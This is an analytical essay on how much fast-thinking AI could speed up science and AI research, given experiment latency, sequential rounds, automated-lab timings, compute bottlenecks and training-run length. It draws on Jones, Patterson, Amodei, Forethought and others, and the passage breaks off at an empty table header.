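Jones concludes that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. The paper applies this to a scenario from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which millions of AI "geniuses" work in a data centre at 10 to 100 times human speed. If *θ* = −1 and more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer, the geniuses do not speed up progress tenfold, however many there are and however fast they think.

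The figure of 225 depends on every machine task becoming infinitely productive, including the work of telescopes and accelerators, and Jones warns that it is even harder to reach if AI does only some of these tasks. By the same algebra, if half of the machine tasks stay as they are, AI that takes over 90% of the human tasks speeds up progress by a factor of about 18 instead of 225. The old equipment then holds progress back more than the remaining human work does.

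Jones's figures are higher than Amdahl's formula gives. If machines accounted for a third of the time a job took, making them infinitely fast would finish it 1.5 times sooner, while Jones gets 2.25. The difference arises because, once the machine tasks cost almost nothing, the laboratory can spend that third of its money on the human tasks as well. The human tasks then get 1.5 times as much money and produce 1.5 times as much, and multiplying the two gains gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. This extra gain depends on whether money can relieve the remaining bottleneck. Hiring more people to run independent studies can do so, but no amount of money will finish a durability test in four months if the material has to age for six.

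### More experiments or quicker ones

A laboratory's throughput is the number of experiments it can complete per unit of calendar time, and spending more money can often raise it. Suppose the furnace project needs sixty one-month experiments, in six rounds of ten, because the results of each round determine what to test next. The experiments take five years with one test furnace and six months, the figure used in the formula, with ten. Adding another ninety furnaces would not save any time, because the researchers can't choose the next experiments until the current round is over. The six rounds are part of the project's critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each step has to wait for the one before it. The *n* in the formula counts such rounds, not individual experiments.

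Computer engineers have long measured both how much data a device can move per second (its bandwidth, a form of throughput) and how long it takes to respond to one request (its latency). Patterson (2004), in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, compared processors, memory, networks and disks over 20 to 25 years. Bandwidth improved by a factor of 120 to 2,200, and latency by a factor of only 4 to 20. A disk from 2003 delivered data about 140 times as fast as one from 1983, but responded only 8 times as fast. As a rule of thumb, latency improved by no more than a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 in the time it took bandwidth to double.

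Patterson gives several reasons, and some of them carry over to laboratories. One is that lower latency also raises bandwidth, but not the reverse. Cutting a furnace test from a month to two weeks doubles the number of tests each furnace can run in a year, while adding a second furnace does not shorten each test. Another is that queues raise bandwidth but increase latency. A long waiting list keeps a laboratory's equipment busy, but each new experiment has to wait its turn. An AI that designs experiments a hundred times as fast as a person could easily create such a queue, so it might need spare equipment to keep latency from rising.

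The blog post *Bountiful Bandwidth Lagging Latency* (2007) quotes an old saying from Patterson's article: "Bandwidth problems can be cured with money." The saying adds that latency is harder because the speed of light is fixed and "you can't bribe God". Few experiments come anywhere near that limit, and latency did improve in all four of the technologies Patterson examined. An agent with a short deadline may therefore find ways to shorten each experiment and reduce the number of rounds, but it cannot count on doing so just by spending more.

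Jones's model measures throughput as progress per dollar. It contains no waiting times, so one AI at a hundred times human speed is equivalent in the model to a hundred copies at human speed if they produce the same amount for the same money. A speed-up of 225 means that a field makes 225 times as much progress from its budget, though any particular project may not finish 225 times sooner.

Cheaper research would reduce the cost of the furnace lining project and the time needed to recover it. If the whole $10 million were research spending and each dollar achieved 2.25 times as much, the AI with *s* = 100 would break even after about a year and a half instead of 2.04 years. If each dollar achieved 225 times as much, the project would cost about $44,000, and the fuel savings would cover that in less than two days. The break-even deadline would still be more than a year, because the six rounds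 of experiments and the six months needed to make and install the lining would take as long as before.

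## Waiting for experiments, and replacing them with thought

The furnace project needs six rounds of experiments because nobody can work out by thought alone which lining will last. Mathematicians rarely have this problem. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that checking a candidate solution in mathematics costs almost nothing and is often instant, while every test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In fields that depend on physical experiments, a fast-thinking AI gets results much sooner only if it can reduce the number of rounds or shorten them.

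### Amodei's five limits

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay that introduced the data centre full of AI geniuses, lists five things that could hold them back:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals do not grow faster for a cleverer experimenter, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
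- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- Laws, institutions and habits restrict what people and machines can do, for example in clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

In the break-even formula, the speed of the outside world sets the latency *L*, while missing data and complexity increase the number of rounds *n*. Amodei thinks these limits are severe at first and ease later as intelligence "routes around" them, with only physical laws staying fixed. For example, an AI might invent a laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals, or help to build a bigger accelerator.

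For biology, Amodei predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. These views are consistent if the obstacle is a fixed delay. Amodei thinks experiments take a certain amount of time and need repeating a certain number of times, however many run in parallel. A delay of a year or two would leave most of a ten-year programme intact but use up all of a one-year programme. On this view, shortening an AI's deadline reduces its progress more than proportionally.

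In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way round them, when AIs would do far more intellectual work than civilisation has ever done on one topic. Nobody can be confident of that, and the objection is strong on a timescale of several decades. But an agent with a deadline has to find a way round in time, and the search may itself require experiments.

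### Answers that old data already contain

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the limits are much weaker than they look. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept Amdahl's point but argue that thought can replace some of the slow part of research. A fast thinker can get more out of old data, find a quicker test, run many tests at once, or build something that works whichever guess turns out to be true.

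Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity as their example of old data. Long before Einstein published the theory, astronomers had measured a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Einstein's theory explained it. They argue that careful thinkers could tell from this that Einstein was right, without waiting for British astronomers to measure how far the sun bends starlight during the eclipse of May 1919.

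They put the wait for that test at eight years, but it was three and a half counting from November 1915, when Einstein completed the theory. Eight years is right only if one counts from 1911, when he published a paper that predicted half the correct bending of starlight by the sun. That mistake helps their case, since he corrected it by further thought and not because an eclipse had shown him wrong.

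But astronomers had spent more than a century collecting the Mercury data, so Einstein didn't have to wait for it. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a quicker test, comparing clocks on satellites, which they say would take less than a day for a civilisation that already had space flight. In 1915, developing rockets would have taken far longer than waiting for an eclipse.

An AI can sometimes improve a scientific model by reanalyzing old data. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent measurements from their earlier study of a defect in boron nitride, a crystal that physicists want to use in tiny sensors. The earlier study had explained the light from the defect with a model of nine energy levels. In four days, and without new measurements, the agent tried 101 model structures and chose one with eleven levels,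 which cut the error of the fit from 2.13 to 0.83.

But the agent also found a family of fourteen-level models that fitted almost as well, with errors of 1.00 to 1.10, and agreed better with existing theory. The old measurements could not show which was right, and according to Reed and colleagues, finding out will take new experiments with stronger laser light and different pauses between pulses. Amodei's particle physicists are in the same position on a larger scale. Thinking harder about old data works when the data can distinguish between the remaining theories, and an agent may not know whether they can until it has tried.

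If several theories remain plausible, an agent can sometimes avoid choosing between them. Yudkowsky and Soares point to GPS satellites, which engineers designed to work with or without Einstein's correction to their clocks. This was easy because there were only two possibilities and a clock is simple to adjust. A furnace lining that had to work under ten incompatible theories of why linings crack might be impossible to make, or might cost more than it saved in fuel.

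### More tests in fewer rounds

Running tests at the same time is the most dependable way to save calendar time. Suppose the lining fails above some temperature, and an engineer wants to find which of 1,024 narrow intervals contains that threshold. Each test holds a sample at one temperature for a month and shows whether it survives.

The method that needs the fewest tests is to test the middle of the range, discard the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeat. This takes ten tests and ten months, because each test depends on the result of the one before. With more furnaces, the engineer could run 31 tests in the first month, dividing the range into 32 blocks of 32 intervals and identifying the block that contains the threshold. Another 31 tests in the second month would find the right interval within that block. In general, *r* rounds of *m* tests can search (*m* + 1)<sup>*r*</sup>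 intervals.

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests | Calendar time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 months |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 5 months |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 2 months |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 month |

Saving the first five months takes five extra tests. Saving the next three takes 47 more, and saving the last one takes another 961. If a test costs $1,000 and the answer is worth $10 million a year, as with the furnace lining, the answer earns back the cost of the 47 tests in less than two days. Earning back the cost of the last 961 takes five weeks, and they save only one month, so the engineer breaks even sooner with two rounds than with one.

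Hanson argues more generally that fields that depend only moderately on the speed of physical processes can spend more to compensate, so their progress slows only modestly. The threshold search fits this claim, since running six times as many tests gives the answer five times sooner. But Hanson does not say how much dependence counts as moderate, and he thinks extra research effort brings diminishing returns. In some measured cases, he says, progress grew roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so doubling progress would take four times as many researchers.

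The threshold search is unusually easy to speed up because the engineer can list every useful test in advance. But often the next experiment depends on the result of the last one. Suppose a project has six experiments in sequence, and each has ten possible results that call for ten different next steps. Running everything in one round would take 111,111 experiments instead of six, because the laboratory would have to cover every possible sequence of results. The researchers would also have to list all the possible results beforehand, and the most useful results are often ones they didn't expect.

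Sometimes an experiment needs the physical product of an earlier one. A chemist cannot measure the strength of a crystal that has not grown yet, however many others are growing at the same time. Running more experiments at once also means that a single mistake can ruin more of them. If the thermometer is wrong, an engineer who tests one sample a month may notice after two or three, while one who tested all 1,023 together has to start again.

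*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in simulated laboratories, builds in the same distinction. Each task allows a fixed number of rounds and a fixed number of experiments per round. The agent must find good designs within those rounds, then submit a program that predicts how untested designs will perform. A faster thinker can think more about each batch of experiments but gets no extra rounds.

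### Where the time goes in automated laboratories

Laboratories that run largely without people show how long the rounds take in practice. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes one at the University of Illinois that improves enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. Machine-learning models choose which variants of an enzyme to make, robots make and test them, and the results are used to train the model that chooses the next batch.

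The team improved two enzymes in four rounds each, with each round taking about a week, and used fewer than 500 variants per enzyme. One of the enzymes releases phosphate, a nutrient, from animal feed, but works poorly outside acidic conditions. Its best new variant was 26 times as active at near-neutral pH. The team improved the other enzyme's desired reaction 16-fold.

Biological steps take up much of each week. The robots put new DNA into bacteria and leave them overnight to form colonies, then pick colonies and leave those overnight to multiply. They have to do this before they can transfer the DNA to the bacteria that will make the enzyme. The rounds also have to run in sequence, because each adds one mutation and the robots usually build the new variants from DNA made in the previous round.

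Singh and colleagues did remove one delay, the usual stop to check that each variant has the right mutation. Their method was correct about 95% of the time, so they skipped the check and accepted a few wrong variants. This is the kind of workaround Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and people thinking at ordinary speed came up with it.

In a quick screening test, the best feed enzyme was 2.6 times as active as the natural one after the first round, 7.5 times after the second, 9 times after the third and 11.1 times after the fourth. An agent with two weeks would therefore have got much of the benefit. Even an AI that chose each batch instantly would have needed about two weeks to get that far by this method.

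A campaign by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks lost most of its time elsewhere. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how GPT-5 designed recipes for making a fluorescent protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots mixed and tested nearly 30,000 recipes over six rounds. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

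The six rounds took six months. A mixture usually had to incubate for only 20 hours, so the six rounds would have needed five days of incubation if all the mixtures in each round had incubated together. Smith and colleagues don't say where the rest of the time went, but they describe what people did between rounds. In the first round, identical mixtures gave such different results that staff had to reformulate some of the ingredients. Later they bought chemicals that GPT-5 had asked for, changed the DNA, and improved the cell extract that makes the protein. When the laboratory was busy, incubation took up to 30 hours, which fits Patterson's account of queues.

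The last three rounds took two months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) dates the record to this period, after GPT-5 had received a computer, a web browser and relevant papers. The better DNA and cell extract arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. The biology did not require most of the six months. Better organisation, spare parts and more staff could shorten that time, but faster thinking would not do so directly.

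Physics experiments can be much quicker. Reed and colleagues also let an AI agent set up and tune a magnetic resonance spectrometer, an instrument that identifies substances from the radio signals of their atomic nuclei. The agent ran 151 experiments in 20.8 hours without supervision, about one every eight minutes. It calibrated the instrument and took its first scored measurement after 3.2 hours. The equivalent work takes an expert about ten hours of full attention by hand, or several days with automated sweeps.

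The agent then tuned one setting at a time until drift in the instrument's readings got in the way. The readings shifted as parts of the instrument warmed and cooled. After a pause of half an hour or more, the signal had moved by over 30 hertz, and the agent was trying to measure it to within 1 hertz. The agent spent most of the last five hours looking for the cause and did not find it. The researchers stopped with 15 hours of the budget left because the agent had run out of settings to adjust. Faster thinking would not have stopped the drift, but better thinking would have helped a little, since a later check found that the agent had overlooked one promising direction.

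Such laboratories also keep people on call. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots that work around the clock in fields from batteries to cancer treatment. If a plate jams at night, the AI has to wait until someone wakes up and frees the plate.

### Inventing a faster experiment first

If experiments are the bottleneck, an AI can start by improving them. The furnace project has six one-month rounds. A new test that gave the same information in half the time would save three months, so it is worth inventing first only if inventing it takes less than three months. In general, a method that makes *n* rounds of length *L* go *k* times as fast saves *nL*(1 − 1/*k*).

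Thinking speed matters here even though it does not shorten any experiment directly. Suppose inventing the new test takes two years of thinking and a one-month trial. A human would spend 25 months on it to save three months of waiting. An AI with *s* = 100 would spend about five weeks, and would finish the project nearly two months sooner than it would without the new test. Its break-even deadline would fall from 2.04 years to about 1.9, ignoring the cost of developing the test.

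The three-month limit applies if the experiments stop while the AI develops the new test. If the laboratory has enough equipment to do both at once, a test that takes longer to develop can still save time. For example, if development takes four months, the laboratory can finish four rounds the old way in the meantime and the last two in one more month, so the experiments take five months instead of six. Each further halving of the time per round saves less. Over all six rounds, a second halving saves six weeks and a third saves only three. The laboratory also has to check the new test's reliability against the old one, which may take a full month by the old method.

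Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, as an example of people noticing and removing bottlenecks. According to NHGRI, the US research institute that helped lead it, the project began in 1990, was expected to finish by the end of 2005 for about $3 billion, and finished two and a half years early for $2.7 billion. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project* (2024) gives part of the credit to a deliberate focus on developing technology.

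The example is sound, but finishing two and a half years early saved only about a sixth of the planned time, which is less than the argument needs. The planners probably already expected the machines to improve somewhat, in which case the full benefit of better technology was larger. The If Anyone Builds It page adds that most of the mapping happened in the final two years. This is hard to reconcile with Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive*, which dates the rough draft of the whole genome to June 2000, nearly three years before the end. The archive does support the broader point, because it records that unexpected progress led the planners to revise their first five-year plan in 1993.

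The project was also an especially good place to invest in tools, because human DNA has about three billion letters and a better way to read them saved time on every stretch that remained. The furnace lining has only six rounds to speed up. An invention that is worth making for a whole field may therefore not be worth making for one agent with one project and a near deadline.

Amodei is optimistic about biology mainly because of tools that many projects share. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his examples is CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s that it occurs naturally in bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He takes this delay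 as a sign that the field was short of ideas rather than experiments. A shortage of ideas probably explains part of the delay, but biologists also needed experiments in those years to find out what CRISPR does for bacteria.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine much more ambitious tools. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, an AI might order a single bacterium that makes them all, or one that takes instructions by radio. Such an organism could save a great deal of waiting, but the AI would first have to develop it using ordinary bacteria and laboratories, in rounds that might take a week each, as they do in Illinois.

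### Simulation

An AI can also replace an experiment with a simulation, which is a calculation of what the experiment would show. Yudkowsky and Soares mention AIs that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. This works because engineers understand a robot's mechanics well enough to write them down, and a computer can simulate many hours of movement in a short time.

How much a fast thinker gains depends on how long the simulation takes. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes AI agents that plan and run chemistry research. In one campaign, an agent searched for useful porous crystals in an 80-minute session. Simulating 80 candidates took less than five minutes, so the agent was the bottleneck. If everything except the simulations had gone ten times as fast, the session would have taken about 12 minutes. Another campaign, on cobalt compounds, used 4.87 hours of GPU computing,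 and the agent's own work took very little time by comparison.

Reed and colleagues' agent also designed a small copper circuit that delivers microwaves to a sample. It ran 418 simulations over six days, which took about 140 hours of computing, or 20 minutes per simulation. More computers could run more designs at once, but the agent would still have to wait for some results because it used early ones to choose later designs. In simulation, the final design produced a field 2.7 times as strong as that of the best design from the agent's first set of trials. The team was still making and testing the real device when it published.

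A simulation also leaves out whatever its makers did not think to include. In another of the group's projects, the agent looked for sequences of pulses that protect a quantum sensor from disturbance, and scored about ten million of them in 16 hours. The best-scoring sequence had an error 753 times smaller than that of a published sequence. But when the researchers added small random differences between the atoms, like those in a real sample, it soon did worse than the published sequence. Another candidate, with a lower score, beat the published one in every condition they tried. A fast-thinking AI could have run this extra check quickly, but only if it knew which imperfections mattered, and people usually learn that from real samples.

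For chaotic systems, even a perfect simulation has a limited reach. Small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially, so an error *ε* at the start becomes *ε*e<sup>*λt*</sup> after a time *t*, where *λ* measures how quickly errors grow. If the largest acceptable error is *δ*, the forecast is useful for a time of

(1/*λ*) ln(*δ*/*ε*)

If errors double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, and thinking faster does not change this. Amodei similarly argues that even a very powerful AI could predict the motion of three bodies orbiting one another under gravity only slightly further ahead than today's computers can, in the general case.

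Inventors can often avoid the problem, because they choose what to build. An engineer who needs a predictable machine can make it from simple parts whose behaviour is known, and test each part separately. An agent forecasting the weather or treating a particular patient has less freedom, because it has to work with a system that already exists.

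## AI research: experiments that run on computers

AI researchers test most of their ideas by running programs. They change a model's design or its training data, train one model with the change and one without, and compare the results. Training takes anything from minutes for a tiny model to months for a leading one, and it uses a lot of computing power, or "compute". This limits how much fast thinking can speed up the research, though it might still help more than in a laboratory, where researchers also wait for physical steps such as growing cells. Forecasters have studied AI research more than any other case, because an AI that improves AI software could use the better software to make the next improvement.

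A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments at once. It can also finish a single experiment sooner if the training divides well among the extra chips. An AI that thinks faster can choose experiments and understand their results sooner, but it has no more chips to run them on.

### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Each researcher imagined their company with every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each with the same skills as the original and a thinking speed of *s* = 30. The company would do 900 times as much thinking. It would have enough extra compute to run the copies, but its compute for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate.

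The researchers first estimated how much sooner they would have finished one of their own projects, and then how long the whole field would take to make a given amount of progress.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Ordinary progress, and the time it would take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years in 1.5 |
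| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 |

Forethought summarises these guesses as progress 2 to 20 times faster. The timing of that progress also matters for an agent with a deadline. The fourth researcher expected three years of progress in under four months, then a much slower pace. The first and fifth expected the pace to pick up later. Within one year, the first researcher's figures imply about a year and a half of progress, the fifth's imply three years and the fourth's more than four. But the fifth researcher expected ten years of progress to arrive sooner than the fourth did.

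Most of the five researchers thought the main obstacle would be the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so more thinking would not speed things up enormously. The copies could still use the compute better by avoiding bugs, stopping failed experiments early and testing ideas on smaller models. The researchers disagreed widely about how much these measures would help. Their estimates of the speed-up from running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from 5% to tenfold. One said that near-perfect choices in experimental design might not be "that much better than what competent researchers already do".

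Small experiments would gain most from faster thinking, because researchers often spend longer writing the code for them than running them. But some methods work only on large models. One researcher pointed out that training on human feedback helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped GPT-1 or GPT-2, so someone who tried it only on the smaller models might have abandoned it.

These are guesses by five people whom the interviewers knew professionally, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews also combine copies with speed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) separates the two with a simple formula, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

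*L*<sup>0.5</sup> × *C*<sup>0.5</sup>

Here *L* is the amount of thinking and *C* is the compute for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies *L* by 30, and progress by the square root of 30, or 5.5. Running 30 times as many copies adds less because the copies duplicate some of one another's work. The paper raises the number of copies to the power 0.6, so the increase multiplies *L* by only 7.7 and progress by 2.8. Together, the extra speed and copies make software progress about 15 times as fast.

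On these assumptions, speed is worth about twice as much as the same multiple of copies. But the exponents are rough estimates, and the formula leaves out waiting times. Forethought's forecast used a lower central figure, a factor of 8 (range 2 to 32), partly because earlier AIs would already have found the easier improvements. In its simulations, software improvements alone had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one.

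### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland start by asking what would happen if researchers had much less time to think. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total compute, equal to ten million H100 chips running for a year.

| Company | Employees | Their ability | Time to work | H100 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
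| SlowCorp | 800 | No better than the median today | 1 week | About 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | The usual mix | 1 year | 10 million |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | All world-class | 50 years | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a real company whose AIs work for one calendar year at 50 times human speed, so its fifty years are subjective time. The 50 includes a factor of about 3 for working around the clock. During working hours, the AIs would be only about 17 times as fast as a person.

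SlowCorp would probably achieve very little in its week, even with so many chips. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to make the same progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should bring a similar gain, and his best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little would need to explain why today's balance of people and chips is special.

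Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several possible explanations. One is that larger teams duplicate more work, so a fiftyfold increase in staff may help less than a fiftyfold cut hurts. They allow for this by giving SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff instead of a fiftieth. If output is proportional to the number of employees raised to the power 0.7 for small teams and 0.3 for large ones, the fivefold and fiftyfold increases in staff each multiply output by about three.

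People also take time to get started on a project, which makes a single week especially unproductive. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this and suggest that readers who are bothered by it give SlowCorp two weeks instead. They also acknowledge that SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp's are only as good as NormalCorp's best. This matters if a few outstanding people produce most of the progress. To compensate, Greenblatt and Lifland could have made AutomatedCorp's staff better than any human, but they thought this would make the comparison harder to imagine.

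A harder objection is economic. A company that spends its money well hires people and buys chips until another dollar brings the same return on either. Cutting either one sharply may then do much more harm than an equally large increase would do good. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water loses most of its crop, but a hundred times as much water as usual hardly improves the harvest. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that AI companies cannot buy much faster or much better people at any price, so the present balance between people and chips is partly an accident. The compute available for research also grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years before they wrote, and AI kept improving.

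Greenblatt and Lifland question whether current researchers already use their chips about as well as anyone could. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same computers. The aliens could believe that they use their chips as well as anyone could, but comparing their research with NormalCorp's would prove them wrong. This thought experiment is a good reason not to assume that human speed is already enough, but it does not show how much more speed would help.

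SlowCorp also has to use methods developed for companies like NormalCorp, even though it has more than 600,000 chips per employee and too little time to finish an ordinary training run. If AI research had always had so few people and so many chips, companies would have automated more of their experiments and designed training runs to finish in a day. SlowCorp would then do better, which weakens the case for expecting AutomatedCorp to be 20 times as fast. AutomatedCorp would have less trouble adapting, because its staff have fifty subjective years to do it.

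The comparison leaves out delays that more chips cannot shorten. AutomatedCorp cannot use its fifty subjective years for a training run that takes five calendar years. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that it could instead do the same training in a tenth of a year on fifty times as many chips. The guess of 20 therefore applies to research whose experiments speed up almost in proportion to the number of chips.

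### Whether compute sets a ceiling

Jones's formula for bottlenecks in research also puts the wheat farm's problem in numbers. Tom Davidson uses a version of it with two inputs in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A "software intelligence explosion" is a feedback process in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without any new hardware. With compute *K* and thinking *L*, the pace of software progress is:

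[*αK*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *α*)*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

The weight *α* (alpha) says how much compute matters at the start, and Davidson sets it to one half. The parameter *ρ* (rho) measures how easily thinking replaces compute, and corresponds to *θ* in Jones's model. Both inputs start at 1. If *ρ* is negative and *L* grows without limit, the second term shrinks to zero, leaving a maximum pace of *α*<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>. With *α* at one half, the maximum is 2<sup>−1/*ρ*</sup>:

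| *ρ* | Maximum pace of software progress, compared with today |
| --- | --- |
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | About 100 times |
| −0.1 | About 1,000 times |
| 0 | No maximum |

The research group Epoch AI argued that limits on compute would soon stop a software explosion, using an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. At that value, software progress could become at most six times as fast, even if the number, speed and intelligence of researchers were unlimited.

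Davidson finds this hard to believe, because an unlimited number of researchers could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, improve every part of the software and come up with much better ideas. Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible and doubts any below about 30, so the most likely values of *ρ* lie between −0.2 and 0. This estimate is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement.

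AI may also improve by several routes, such as better training data, better experiments on small models, or better tools for existing models. Progress slows to the formula's maximum only if compute holds back all of them. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can also run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. So even if research depends on experiments, their number can grow without more chips.

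Davidson argues that experiments near the size of the largest models are not essential to software progress, though a sceptic could object that only those experiments count and that they grow along with the models. According to Davidson, they have become scarcer over the past decade because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If they were essential, software progress should have slowed, and it did not.

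Davidson also distrusts the economic estimates. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not of workers who think better or faster. They also cover short periods, and firms get more out of extra labour once they have reorganised their work. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks, which is one way their speed could loosen the limit. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that software progress will multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year without more hardware.

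The formula also shows that Greenblatt and Lifland's argument depends on the value of *ρ*. If *ρ* = 0, dividing the amount of thinking by 50 makes progress seven times slower, and multiplying it by 50 makes progress seven times faster. If *ρ* = −0.4, the same changes make progress 14 times slower and only 3.5 times faster. A person can therefore expect SlowCorp to do very badly and still doubt that AutomatedCorp would do very well.

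But the maximum also depends on *α*, the weight of compute, which nobody has measured well either. At *ρ* = −0.4, lowering *α* from one half to one third would raise the maximum from about 6 times today's pace to about 16. A lower *α* means that a shortage of thinking holds research back more than a shortage of chips does. That could be the case now, since, as Greenblatt and Lifland point out, today's balance need not be special.

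### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers' thinking can replace each other from AI companies' own choices. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all, to measure how much more compute per employee the companies used when compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A large increase would mean that the two inputs are easy to swap. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures this response and equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). Thinking can replace compute without limit if *σ* is above 1, but only up to a maximum if it is below 1.

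Their first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that compute is no barrier. For the second, they counted experiments the size of a leading model instead of raw compute, and got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

The estimates differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to a researcher, while the largest models grew so much that a leading-scale experiment became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right, so their two results depend on the same question that Davidson and the sceptic dispute.

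The second estimate is also weak because, without direct figures for research compute, the paper assumes that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As the paper acknowledges, this makes the number of leading-scale experiments the same for every company and year, so it is hard to estimate how a company responds when that number changes. The first estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if compute prices are calculated differently. A value of 0.89 implies a maximum pace, which is more than 300 times today's if *α* is one half.

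In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reviewed changes in language-model design since about 2017 to see whether each one already helped small models. They also tested several on a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million weights, measuring how much more compute the model would need to do equally well without them.

Three methods that help models of any size together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The largest advances mainly help large models. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all modern language models, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50 for large models but by little or nothing for very small ones. Josephson estimates that such advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain from better algorithms.

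This counts against the idea that a fast thinker could find everything important in tiny experiments. But nearly all the scale-dependent gains came from a single invention and its offshoots, so the pattern rests on very few cases. The team also left out changes made after a model's main training, a stage at which researchers often work with smaller models. In reply to Davidson, Josephson suggests that leading laboratories spot promising methods in medium-sized experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s. If so, a company with hundreds of thousands of chips could run many such experiments at once, and the number of runs it could do at the scale of leading models would matter less than the sceptic thinks.

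### The time a training run takes

A company with plenty of compute still has to wait for training to finish. When Davidson wrote, the best models took about three months to train, which is 25 subjective years for an AI with *s* = 100. This wait is pure latency, because nobody can use the new model until the run ends, even if the excellent ideas behind it took only an afternoon to find.

Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (Forethought, 2025) estimates how much retraining slows down a software explosion. The model starts when an AI has just become able to do all AI research and is making software progress about ten times as fast as people did. In one version, each improvement helps the AI immediately. In the other, half of the compute goes to research and half to continual retraining, so better methods take effect only as the new training builds up.

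Both versions run until the equations reach infinity. Real progress would stop at some limit before that, so the times are useful mainly for comparison. They depend on how many times software must double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 30 days | Retraining, first run took 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
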